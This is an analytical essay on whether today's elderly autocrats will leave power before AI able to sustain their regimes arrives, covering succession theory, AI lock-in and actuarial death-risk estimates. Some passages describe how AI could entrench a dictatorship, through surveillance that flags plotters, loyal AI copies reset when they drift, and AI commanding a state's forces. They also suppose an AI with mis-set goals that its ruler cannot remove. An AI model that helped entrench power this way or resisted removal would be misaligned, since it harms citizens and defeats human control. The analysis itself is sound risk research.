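# Will today's ageing autocrats leave power before or after transformative AI?

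## Why a ruler's death matters and what AI could change

On 3 September 2025, an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. Xi said people might soon reach 150, and Putin said through an interpreter that organ transplants could bring "immortality" (Troianovski and Buckley, *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*).

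Xi is now 73 and Putin is 74. Both are autocrats, meaning that each holds supreme power and voters cannot remove him through free and fair elections. Several other powerful autocrats are as old or older. Many forecasts have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, arriving while these men could still be alive. A ruler could therefore leave power before or after AI becomes good enough to keep his government going without him.

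The order could matter because death has so far limited how long one person's rule can last. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan concludes that, as far as technology goes, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AI could do this. Dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness such as the dictator's death, and AI systems, which would be hard to "kill", could keep the leadership going through such moments. In both of Caplan's examples, though, the ruler's death ended his personal grip and much of his policy but not the regime (the group in power and the rules by which it governs). The Communist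 Party held the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin's death, and it still governs China.

### The trouble with heirs

Succession, the transfer of supreme power from one ruler to the next, causes an autocrat trouble long before he dies. Officials and generals stay loyal because the ruler rewards them with money, posts and protection, and an old ruler can promise these only for as long as he lives. If nobody knows who comes next, his supporters expect a fight and start preparing for it. Some may even attempt a coup before he dies, since whoever succeeds becomes the person everybody else rallies around. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem.

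Naming an heir is the obvious remedy, but it gives the heir a motive for a coup, because the heir takes the throne as soon as the ruler is gone, and the means to carry it out, because the title attracts followers. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Most exits from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 were unconstitutional, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those, according to figures that Kokkonen and Sundell take from the political scientist Milan Svolik.

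Heirs also have reason to be afraid. The British magazine Prospect describes the post of Mao's nominated successor as one of the most dangerous jobs in China. Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) counts 27 Chinese crown princes since 221 BC who lost their titles. The monarch who demoted them, or the next one, executed 21 of them.

Zhou models this mutual fear mathematically. In each period the ruler may die, with a probability that rises as he ages. If he lives, the heir gathers power, quickly or slowly, and decides whether to move against the ruler. If the heir stays loyal, the ruler decides whether to dismiss him. At first the heir is too weak to threaten anyone. The danger comes in the middle, when the heir has grown strong and the ruler is still healthy. By the end the ruler is dying, gains little from dismissing the heir, and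 would like his regime to survive him.

In the model, picking a weak heir also doesn't solve the ruler's problem. When the ruler dies, the heir takes over successfully with probability S + w (capped at 1), where S is the heir's power relative to the ruler's and w is the protection that institutions give to the handover. A low S makes an heir safe to appoint but likely to fall afterwards. A high w makes the handover more likely to succeed without giving the heir more power while the ruler is alive, so a ruler who wants both a safe old age and a lasting regime should want a high w.

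Kokkonen and Sundell compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that those whose eldest sons inherited ran a substantially lower risk of deposition. They argue that an eldest son is the one obvious candidate and is young enough to wait for the throne. Modern autocracies more often use parties and constitutions to settle succession. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng contrasts Tanzania, where presidents seldom reshuffle the vice-presidency and its holder is the clear constitutional successor, with Guinea under Sékou Touré, who faced very few constraints. Meng argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) that a good succession rule has to let the old ruler leave and the new one take over peacefully.

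Naming an heir can still help a ruler. In Konrad and Mui's model, from *The prince—or better no prince?*, an appointed heir can protect the ruler from other challengers even while threatening him. A fixed order of succession is not always safe either. In Zhou's model, it can cause immediate conflict if it forces the ruler to accept an heir who is already strong.

The difficulty is worst in a personalist regime, where power lies with the ruler and not with a party, an army or a royal family. A general who got his command through the ruler's favour has no particular obligation to the successor. The successor has to make a new bargain with each such supporter, while they consider whether they could do better under somebody else. Few personalist regimes have outlasted their founders, and those that did often passed from father to son, as with the Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti.

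Russia and China have both moved in this direction. *Putin's Musings on Immortality Highlight His Glaring Succession Dilemma* (Benson, 2025) describes a political system that Putin has remade in his own image, and a constitution that since 2020 has allowed him to stay until 2036. Prospect recounts how Deng introduced term limits and a more collective leadership in China to make successions orderly, and how Xi has ended both.

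Even a smooth handover may not preserve what the ruler cared about. Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain in 1969, and the prince promised to keep the regime. Franco died in 1975 and Juan Carlos took over as planned, but Spain soon became a democracy.

### Three degrees of continuity

AI provides continuity if it keeps a ruler's policies and control in force after the ruler dies. It could do so to very different degrees, which arguments about "AI dictatorship" tend to treat as the same.

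In the first degree, a human successor rules and AI helps them keep control. For example, a president's son might take over at forty with few friends in the army. An AI system could search officers' messages, travel and bank records and flag two generals who have begun to meet in private, and the son could retire them before they recruit a third. In Zhou's terms, the system raises w because it protects the handover, so the son need not have built up a dangerous following while his father was alive.

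*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could help here. It could process vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and it could replace some of the people whose loyalty is in doubt. A regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep renewing its AI workforce with copies of it. The surveillance may not need very good AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian control under various political regimes. It finds that the features responsible, including mass data integration, overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, are not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced systems.

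That finding is about controlling a population in ordinary times, however, and a succession is a harder test. Surveillance helps whoever reads the output. If the head of the security service reads it before the president's son does, he could use it to challenge the son for power. AI workers raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide in advance whose orders they will follow. An AI built to obey the ruler personally is no use to his heir unless control of it passes on with the office.

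In the second degree, the AI applies the dead ruler's instructions and human custodians make others obey them. Suppose a ruler spends his last years having engineers train a model on his decisions and on a long written testament, which forbids national elections and any treaty that cedes a certain province, and keeps the state oil company in his family. After his death, a council of five guardians submits every draft decree and senior appointment to the model, and the security services carry out only what it has approved.

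An ordinary testament doesn't cover questions its author did not foresee, so the heirs argue over what he would have wanted. A model could answer those questions too. If the elite accepted its answers, they would have something to coordinate on, which they lack when a ruler dies without an heir. This arrangement is meant to address the Juan Carlos problem.

Its weak point is the guardians. They can stop asking the model, retrain it, or quarrel over which version is the true one, and a guardian who wants power has a strong incentive to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. If so, the guardians might be unable to defect. But that would take technical and political advances beyond a model that imitates the ruler well.

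In the third degree, the AI governs by itself. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gives the standard example in an article on totalitarian regimes that might last for millennia. A dictator tells an advanced AI to keep pursuing certain goals after his death and gives it full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources. Digital error correction, which uses redundant information to detect and repair corrupted data, helps keep the AI's goals constant. There is no human successor who could change course, and no custodian can switch the AI off.

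80,000 Hours thinks this outcome is unlikely. Its rough calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century below 1%, and it gives a 5% chance of success to a dictator who has the technical means and tries. Those figures are for a regime that dominates much of the world and lasts almost forever. They are little help in judging whether an AI could run one country for ten years after its ruler's death, which would be enough to change how much the death mattered.

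A more basic objection is that the ruler could not control such an AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they govern by threats and cannot threaten a machine into confession or compliance. This is a prediction, not a finding, and it matters much more for an AI that commands an army than for software that only sorts through bank records. An AI with an army would threaten the ruler as a crown prince does, but with better weapons. If its makers had set its goals correctly, it would also be the ideal heir, since it could wait forever and would want nothing for itself. If they had not, the ruler might discover the mistake only when it was too late to remove it from command.

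These degrees require very different things. Helping an heir takes data, analysts' skills and a police force that acts on the results. Applying a testament takes a model whose judgement the elite will accept in cases nobody foresaw. Governing alone takes the ability to do nearly everything a state's officials do, along with command of its weapons. AI could therefore become able to provide continuity in one of these senses years before another, so a prediction of when this will happen means little unless it specifies the degree.

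### Before, during and after

Every succession can then fall into one of three periods:

- Before: the ruler leaves when no AI able to supply continuity exists anywhere.
- During: such AI exists somewhere, but the ruler's own state does not yet have it or does not yet rely on it.
- After: the ruler's own state relies on it.

Each state has its own periods, so two states can be in different ones in the same year. If a laboratory in one country builds such an AI in 2033, and a ruler elsewhere dies in 2034 before his government has one, his death falls in the "during" period, even if a neighbouring government already depends on the technology. A regime that has bought such a system but still runs on telephone calls between old comrades does not count as relying on it.

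Today's surveillance tools would end the "before" period only if they could hold a regime together through a death that would otherwise have broken the ruler's system of control, not just help the police. Whether a system meets this standard is a matter of judgement, especially when the AI helps a human heir, and people who agree on every fact about the system might still disagree.

Sorting successions in this way means comparing two dates. The first is when the ruler leaves power, whether through death, illness, retirement, a coup or a killing. Iran's Ali Khamenei, for example, was killed in February 2026, and his son succeeded him (Gambrell, Metz and colleagues, *Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's supreme leader, has been named his successor*, 2026). The second date is when AI able to supply continuity arrives, first in the world and then in the ruler's own state.

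Nobody knows when a ruler will leave power or when transformative AI will arrive. Each forecast is a probability distribution, a spread of possible years with a chance attached to each, and forecasters disagree widely about the AI one. The event with the earlier median date is not always the one more likely to happen first. In an invented example, a ruler is equally likely to leave in 2030, 2036 or 2042, and the AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2031 and otherwise arrives in 2050. The AI's median date is 2031, five years before the ruler's, yet the ruler has a 60% chance of leaving first. That is the 40% chance that the AI arrives in 2050 plus the 20% chance that it arrives in 2031 and he leaves in 2030.

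That calculation assumes that the two dates are independent, but they may well be connected. Organ transplants will probably not do what Putin hopes, since ageing affects the whole body, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) notes. But AI that speeds up medical research, or that helps bodyguards catch plotters, could appear some years before AI that can run a government. It would then keep rulers alive and in office during those years, and the calculation would understate the chance that they are still there when the more capable AI arrives.

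## Three views on which comes first and whether it matters

Some people expect transformative AI to arrive while today's autocrats are still in office, which would make these autocrats the first rulers who need no human successor. Others expect the rulers to die first, because they think governments will take decades to trust AI with their work. A third view is that the order hardly matters, because autocracies usually continue after their rulers die.

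Hardly anyone has argued about the timing directly, so each view below combines works that deal with parts of it. The premises are numbered so that later evidence can be matched to them. The letter before each number marks the view, with A for "AI first", D for "death first" and R for "the regime survives regardless".

### AI comes first

- A1. Harsh regimes soften or end largely because their rulers die and the successors are less committed.
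- A2. Advanced AI could store a ruler's aims, apply them to new situations and enforce them without drift.
- A3. A ruler could make such an AI serve him, and could hand it enough of the state for this to matter.
- A4. His state will rely on such an AI before he leaves power.

A1 comes from Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Totalitarian governments try to control every important part of life, and the main examples did not last long. In a 2005 preview of the chapter on Econlib, Caplan asked whether their short duration was "inherent or accidental". If it was accidental, later tyrants could learn from those governments' mistakes and last much longer.

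Caplan told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union could have stayed as it was, but its leaders lost faith in their own system. One reason is that a regime's later leaders differ from its founders, who tend to be true believers who take enormous risks. Once stable, the regime attracts what Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, calls "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", and after two generations they vastly outnumber the believers. The other reason is that officials of the totalitarian state notice free countries growing richer, and in time the free countries' armies pull ahead too.

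Caplan argues that a regime that kept its future leaders ignorant of all this would fall dangerously behind its rivals. So it has to let them see the outside world, and what they see demoralises them.

Caplan's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev. In Econlib (2010), he says that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. He also gives chance a role, suggesting that Deng Xiaoping may have lost his revolutionary faith when Red Guards crippled his son.

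According to 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan put the chance that a Stalin who never aged would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, disagreed. One reason to doubt the estimate is the low annual risk it implies. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before that discussion, so to have an 80% chance of lasting until then, he would have needed an average risk of losing power of only about 0.34% a year (0.9966^65 ≈ 0.8). That figure has to cover every coup, uprising, lost war and assassination. Coups by insiders alone have removed so many autocrats that 0.34% looks far too low for an ordinary one, though Stalin was hardly ordinary. A1 can still be true if Caplan's number is wrong, but an autocrat who didn't age could still be overthrown by his colleagues.

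The main source for A2 is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* calls it the most extensive treatment its writers know of how feasible it would be for a ruler to use AI to entrench himself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that can do the mental work people do.

The argument starts from the point that a ruler's values sit in a brain that ages and dies, whereas an AI's goals are digital information, which people can copy exactly and repair when it decays. For example, a system could keep three copies of every bit and regularly correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two go wrong together is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million. With five copies,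 the chance that a majority fails is about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and a saboteur who can reach every copy can defeat the scheme however many there are.

Even a perfectly preserved text can be ambiguous, as disputes over constitutions show, so Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving a mind that understands the ruler's values and can reason about them. This could be an AI that has learned what he wanted, or a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular person did, though nobody can yet make one of a human. Suppose that twenty years after the ruler's death a neighbouring state offers a customs union, which he never considered. His officials start the saved mind from its original state, brief it on the offer and ask for a decision. They start again from the same state for the next question,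 so the mind never ages or changes its opinions through long experience of office.

The remaining issue is enforcement. The AIs that do the daily work have to learn on the job, which can change their judgement. The institution can test them against the saved original and reset any that have drifted. It can also have many AIs check one another, so that one faulty system can do little harm by itself. If AIs also staff the army and police, the institution does not have to win over each new generation of officers.

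Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. They argue that this would be feasible but don't say that it is likely. The same methods would preserve a liberal constitution just as well as a dictatorship.

If A2 is right, AI would also get a regime out of Caplan's dilemma. An AI could study foreign science and copy foreign weapons every day without coming to prefer life abroad, which no human heir can promise.

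A3 is the weak part. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what an institution could do once it has AGI and the power to defend itself. An autocrat has to reach that position while his government is still staffed by people. His generals can see that each new automated unit makes them easier to dismiss, and they still command the troops for now. He also has to trust that the AI's makers set its goals correctly. On the other hand, he only needs to hold power in one country, and for much less than a million years.

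An autocrat would still face threats from foreign rivals and his own people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists external competition, internal resistance and succession as the forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. It argues that AI could help a dictator against all three, but that new technology could also help his opponents share information.

None of these writers argues for A4 by comparing AI forecasts with the life expectancy of a living ruler. Caplan would probably not accept A2 either. In *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, an interview with the Utilitarian Podcast, he groups AI risk with fanciful scenarios that have always gripped people's imaginations, such as immortality and rings of invisibility. A few of these, like human flight, have come true, but most haven't. But he says a prediction market giving a 10% chance of very serious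 AI risk would change his mind a lot. The view that AI comes first therefore combines Caplan's account of succession with accounts of AI by people who were not writing about Xi or Putin.

### Death comes first

- D1. What matters is when a ruler's own state relies on AI, which may be long after somebody invents it.
- D2. Organisations take decades to hand important work over to a new technology, however good it is.
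- D3. Autocracies cannot go much faster than anybody else.
- D4. The present rulers do not have decades left in office.

D1 follows from the definition of the "after" period. D2 is the central claim of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may well transform society, but over decades and through institutions that people run.

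They separate several steps that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a better method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work and rules around them. Each step has its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains took about forty years, because they came from rebuilding the whole factory around many small motors.

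AI spreads even more slowly into work where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly picking up what doctors already suspected.

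A system for detecting coups could go wrong in the same way. If its engineers train it on the files of officers the security service has arrested, it may learn to recognise people the service already distrusts and miss a plotter nobody suspects. Its misses would also be harder to count than those of a hospital's sepsis system, because coups are much rarer than sepsis and a ruler may not survive the first one his system fails to predict.

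Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it. If they are right, living people would supervise a dead ruler's AI and could change its instructions.

They were not writing about autocrats, so D3 needs a separate argument, and I think the case for it is fair at best. An autocrat can ignore the privacy laws, courts and unions that slow adoption in a democracy, but he can't make a system reliable by decree. He also has a personal reason for caution, since he would be the first victim of an AI that turned out to obey somebody else. Yet age may make him less careful, and a 78-year-old ruler with no heir he trusts might accept a system that a hospital would reject.

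Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret. This is a large omission here, because soldiers and secret policemen decide most contested successions. Slow diffusion is also a poor reason to doubt that AI will soon help a human heir keep control, since police forces already use surveillance software. It is a much stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon interpret a dead ruler's testament or govern alone.

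Which comes first depends heavily on how quickly states adopt AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to run most of a government's work exists in 2032. If a state takes twenty years to rely on it, it will do so in 2052, when Xi would turn 99 and Putin 100. If it takes five, it will do so in 2037, when both men would be in their mid-eighties. People who agree on when the AI will be invented could therefore still disagree on whether these leaders will leave power before states rely on it.

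Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developed and deployed in the near future. D2 therefore describes how states will take up AI that still has serious gaps, and may not apply to AI without them.

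AI has become far more capable since then. This makes strong AGI look closer, which counts against the view that death comes first. It doesn't directly refute D2, because a model can solve a famous mathematics problem without any ministry changing how it promotes officers. D2 would be refuted if governments let AI make decisions about promotions, budgets or the command of troops within a few years of it becoming able to.

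### The order matters little

- R1. When a ruler dies naturally, most of the elite do better by agreeing on a successor than by fighting over the post.
- R2. They can usually agree, because the ruler, the party or the family has prepared the ground.
- R3. Most autocratic regimes therefore survive a ruler's death without any help from AI.
- R4. Whether the regime survives matters more than whether the dead ruler's own policies do.

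The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz argue for the first three in *When Dictators Die* (2016). At the time, eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and in declining health to varying degrees. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz thought this offered little hope for democracy. Most changes of leader create an opening for a change of regime, but the two expected these dictators to leave behind the resilient systems they had built.

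The reasoning is that a fatal heart attack, unlike a coup or a revolution, doesn't bring an organised rival backed by guns or crowds. The ministers and the police chief still control their ministries and police, and they all know they could lose everything in a public fight. They don't have to like the successor, as long as they expect to do better under him than in a struggle.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a minister values his present position at 10, the top job at 30, and losing at 0. If he fights, there is a 20% chance that the regime collapses. If it survives, he has a 25% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 30 = 6 to him, so he accepts the successor and keeps his 10. But if he thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor will purge him, accepting is worth only 5, and he fights. The argument for R1 therefore depends on insiders believing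 that they will be safe, and a new autocrat has trouble convincing them of that.

Personalist regimes ought to have the most trouble here, since the old bargains were all with the ruler. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, Goldring and Ward (2025) describe how such a ruler can prepare by helping to build his successor a power base of people from outside the ruler's own inner circle. After the handover, the successor governs with these people and pushes the old inner circle aside. Later he also turns on some members of his own power base.

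This supports R2 and is awkward for R1, because it shows how even a very personal dictatorship can survive a succession. The old ruler's closest associates do have reason to fear the heir, and eventually the heir's own supporters do too. The succession can still hold if the heir deals with one group at a time, so that those who are safe this year see no reason to rescue those who aren't. It also takes preparation, which a ruler who refuses to think about his own death won't have done.

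Prospect considers orderly succession increasingly unlikely as the world moves towards strongman rule. Even if that is true, R3 could still hold, because a regime can survive a violent succession. After Stalin died, his colleagues had his former security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, arrested and shot, and the Communist Party went on governing.

R4 is a value judgement, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz do not argue for it in this form. They asked whether rulers' deaths lead to democracy. Someone who asks instead how many people the government kills will care a great deal about the difference between Mao and Deng, although the same party ruled under both. Caplan cares about that difference, so he could accept R1, R2 and R3 and still think a ruler's death extremely important.

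None of the three works on this side deals with AI, so the conclusion that the order matters little needs another step. If a regime survives its ruler's death, it will still exist when AI arrives and can then use AI to secure itself. Whichever event comes first, the same party or family ends up with the same tools. This argument fails if it matters who is in charge when AI arrives, or if the succession gives people a rare chance to change the system before those tools exist.

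### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three views. They do not all need an answer to each one.

| Question | AI comes first | Death comes first | The order matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long will the present rulers last? | Until their own states rely on AI (A4) | Not until then (D4) | Any answer will do |
| When will usable AI arrive? | Within the rulers' remaining years in office (A4) | Decades from now in government, even if laboratories have it sooner (D2, D3) | Any answer will do |
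| What do successions change? | A great deal, including how harshly the state governs (A1) | Any answer will do for the timing | Little that matters, since the regime survives (R3, R4) |
| Which order is most dangerous? | AI before death, because death then no longer limits a tyrant's rule | No answer needed for the timing | Neither is much worse than the other |

The first two questions are about dates, and the last two are about whether the dates matter. A person can therefore hold two of these views at once. For example, someone can think that Putin will die long before Russia trusts an AI with anything important, and also that his death will change little. A1 and R3 are compatible too, because regimes can survive and soften at the same time. Only A4 and D4 are incompatible, because they are opposite answers about the same ruler and the same AI.

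Even that disagreement disappears if the two sides have different degrees of continuity in mind. Both may be right if those who say AI comes first are thinking of a surveillance system and those who say death comes first are thinking of a machine head of state.

A count of regimes that outlived their rulers can support R3, but it provides little evidence about A1, which concerns what governments do. Assessing A1 requires comparing killings, prisoners, censorship and economic policy before and after a ruler's death, and asking how much of the change would have happened anyway.

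Even if AI-first is the dangerous order, an old ruler's death before the technology is ready does not remove all of the danger. Suppose a ruler dies in 2030 and a man of 55 takes over. The successor could have 25 years in office, during which his government might come to rely on AI. If he is as harsh as his predecessor, the country will have a younger tyrant with more time to wait for the technology. If Caplan is right about later generations, the successor will probably be milder, and it would then matter very much that he, rather than the old man, was in charge when the AI arrived. A succession in the years in between would also be dangerous, because one faction might use AI to seize power from the others.

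## How long the present rulers are likely to stay in power

A ruler's death is much easier to forecast than a coup, revolt or retirement, because death rates rise with age in a very regular way. It therefore makes sense to estimate the risk of death first, and then how much the other ways of leaving power add to it.

### Thirteen rulers

The table covers ten elderly rulers and, for comparison, three younger ones, as of 6 December 2026. The last column gives each man's approximate chance of dying within a year, calculated with a formula explained below.

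| Ruler | Born | Age | Years in power | Known heir | Annual death risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 15 June 1953 | 73 | 14 | None | 3.3% |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 7 October 1952 | 74 | 26 | None | 3.6% |
| Alexander Lukashenko, Belarus | 30 or 31 August 1954 | 72 | 32 | None | 3.0% |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey (classification disputed) | 26 February 1954 | 72 | 23 | None | 3.0% |
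| Paul Biya, Cameroon | 13 February 1933 | 93 | 44 | None; vice-presidency vacant | 22.1% |
| Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea | 5 June 1942 | 84 | 47 | His son Teodorín, the vice-president | 9.4% |
| Yoweri Museveni, Uganda | 15 September 1944 | 82 | 40 | His son Muhoozi, contested | 7.8% |
| Denis Sassou Nguesso, Congo-Brazzaville | 23 November 1943 | 83 | 29, after an earlier spell in 1979–92 | None; his son Denis-Christel is often mentioned | 8.5% |
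| Isaias Afwerki, Eritrea | 2 February 1946 | 80 | 35 | None | 6.4% |
| King Salman, Saudi Arabia | 31 December 1935 | 90 | 11 | His son Mohammed, the crown prince | 16.6% |
| Kim Jong Un, North Korea | 8 January 1984 (uncertain) | 42 | 14 | None; his daughter is often mentioned | 0.2% |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 31 August 1985 | 41 | 9 as crown prince | None | 0.2% |
| Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran | 8 September 1969 | 57 | Under 1 | None | 0.7% |

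News reports from August to November 2026 show that Xi, Putin, Lukashenko, Biya and Museveni were still in power. For the other rows, we used published dates of birth and accession and assumed that each ruler is still in office.

Erdogan is a borderline case. Opposition parties in Turkey compete in real elections and won the largest cities in 2024, but the authorities jailed his main rival, the mayor of Istanbul, in 2025. People who study Turkey disagree about whether voters could still remove him.

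King Salman is an odd case because his son, Mohammed bin Salman, has run the government for years and is also prime minister. If the autocrat is whoever actually holds supreme power, Mohammed is already the autocrat, and the king's death would change Mohammed's title more than his power.

Few of the older men have a settled heir. Biya has ruled Cameroon since 6 November 1982. A constitutional reform brought back the post of vice-president in the spring of 2026, but seven months later he had still not filled it, according to allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026). Lukashenko says he is not preparing any of his sons for the presidency (Vedomosti's *Лукашенко заявил, что не готовит своих сыновей в президенты* (2026)). He told a French magazine that the next president will be whoever the people elect, as the state-run SB News' *Lukashenko on his successor as President* reports. *The state as a family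 business?* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes his vagueness to a deep fear of setting up any clear way to transfer power.

Museveni's family has gone furthest in publicly planning a succession, but it has met opposition within the ruling party. His son Muhoozi Kainerugaba, who commands the army, announced in August that he would run for president in 2031 (Reuters' *Son of Uganda's president says he will stand for top job* (2026)). He added that his father would be his campaign manager, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). On 10 November the ruling party's 28-member executive committee began voting on the succession, but stopped early after several members spoke against Muhoozi. The reported tally at that point was four in favour and three against (Africa Confidential's *Museveni's dynastic succession falters* (2026)). By the formula below, Museveni has about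 a one-in-three chance of dying before the campaign ends.

Xi and Putin have no designated successors either, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) and Siklós's *Mi jön Putyin után?* (2026).

### From one year's risk to fifteen

Demographers forecast survival with a life table. They start with an imaginary group of people of the same age and apply a country's recorded death rates to it, year by year. If 1,000 men aged 73 have a 3.4% chance of dying in the first year, 34 of them die. The survivors are a year older, so their risk is now about 3.7%, and 36 more die in the second year. Another 38 die in the third. After five years, 810 are left.

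Most life tables use the death rates of a single recent year. They therefore leave out future progress in medicine, and future epidemics too.

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates grow by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. At a growth rate of 0.095, typical for older men, the risk of death rises by about 10% a year and doubles every 7.3 years. Biya is twenty years older than Xi, so by this rule his risk is nearly seven times as high.

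The rule makes it possible to replace the whole life table with two numbers. Let h be the ruler's annual death risk today and b the rate at which it grows. After t years the risk has reached h × e^(bt). Adding up the risk over every moment from now until then gives a total of (h/b)(e^(bt) − 1). Each moment's risk applies only to men who are still alive, so the chance of surviving t years falls exponentially with that total:

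S(t) = exp(−(h/b)(e^(bt) − 1))

For a man with h = 3.3% and b = 0.095, h/b is 0.347. Over ten years e^(bt) is 2.586, so the accumulated risk is 0.347 × 1.586, or 0.551. His chance of surviving the ten years is e^(−0.551), or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of dying. The same calculation gives a 19% chance of death within five years and 67% within fifteen. The chance reaches 50% after about eleven and a half years.

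The rate h measures the risk of death at one instant, and that risk keeps rising during the year, so h differs from the chance of dying within the year. For Xi, h is 3.3% and the chance over the year is 3.4%, a difference too small to matter. For Biya, h is 22% and the chance is 21%.

Xi and Putin are the two rulers who matter most to the question about AI. For an average Chinese man of Xi's age, h is about 3.3%. For an average Russian man of Putin's age, it is nearer 5.5%, and b is closer to 0.07 because Russian men's death rates are already high in middle age and climb more slowly afterwards. These numbers are rounded estimates, not entries from an official table, but the answer isn't very sensitive to them. If Xi's true h is a fifth higher or lower than 3.3%, his chance of dying within ten years becomes 48% or 36% instead of 42%.

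On these figures, Xi has an even chance of dying by the middle of 2038, when he would be about 85. Putin has an even chance of dying by around the end of 2035, when he would be 83. Putin's chance of dying is 28% within five years, 55% within ten and 77% within fifteen.

Xi is heading for a fourth term at the party congress in the autumn of 2027. If he gets the usual five years, he has about a 23% chance of dying before the term ends in 2032. The Russian constitution lets Putin stay until 2036, and an average Russian man of his age has a slightly more than 50% chance of dying before then.

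### How many will die each year

The table uses the same curve for every ruler, with a risk of 3.3% at age 73 and b = 0.095, whatever his country's average. This is crude, but these men don't live like their countrymen, and a single curve makes them easy to compare.

The last column sums to about 0.85 expected deaths a year. The chance that at least one of the thirteen dies within the next year is lower, about 60%, because the average also counts the possibility of two or more deaths. The expected number of deaths is 3.8 over five years and 6.7 over ten. If old age were the only thing that removed rulers, about half the list would be gone by the end of 2036.

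These deaths will probably be concentrated in Cameroon, Saudi Arabia and a few other countries that are not building advanced AI systems of their own. Biya and King Salman account for almost half of the expected total, which is a little under one death a year. Xi and Putin, who have the largest arsenals, are among the youngest rulers on the list and together account for 0.07 deaths a year, or about one-twelfth of the total.

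Leaving out the king, on the grounds that his son already holds power, cuts the expected total to 0.68 deaths a year.

### A ruler is not an average man

Rulers get doctors on call, regular scans and an ambulance that follows them around. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) compares each leader's age with the life expectancy of Swedes at the time, whatever country the leader ran. It uses Sweden because earlier research had found that political elites tend to live about as long as the best medicine of their era allows, rather than about as long as their own populations.

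This matters most for Putin. Heavy drinking and smoking explain much of the high mortality of Russian men, and by most accounts he does little of either, so the 5.5% is probably too high for him.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, leaders who depended on the smallest groups of supporters died on average 4.5 years short of Swedish life expectancy. The gap suggests that the job is hazardous, but it is not a clean measure of medical care, since about 15% of these leaders were killed.

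Holding power may shorten leaders' lives. In a 2015 BMJ study, Andrew Olenski and colleagues compared 279 elected heads of government in 17 countries with 261 candidates who had run for the same offices but never held them. Runners-up are a useful comparison because they are also ambitious, well connected and usually rich. After adjustment for age, the winners lived 2.7 fewer years after their last election than the runners-up, and their risk of death at any given time was about 23% higher. The estimate was uncertain enough that the true increase in risk could have been close to zero.

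Holding office may be less stressful for an autocrat than for an elected leader because he doesn't have to campaign every few years, or more stressful because he could be killed if he loses power. Nobody has a comparison group of men the same age who tried to become dictators, failed, and now live as private citizens.

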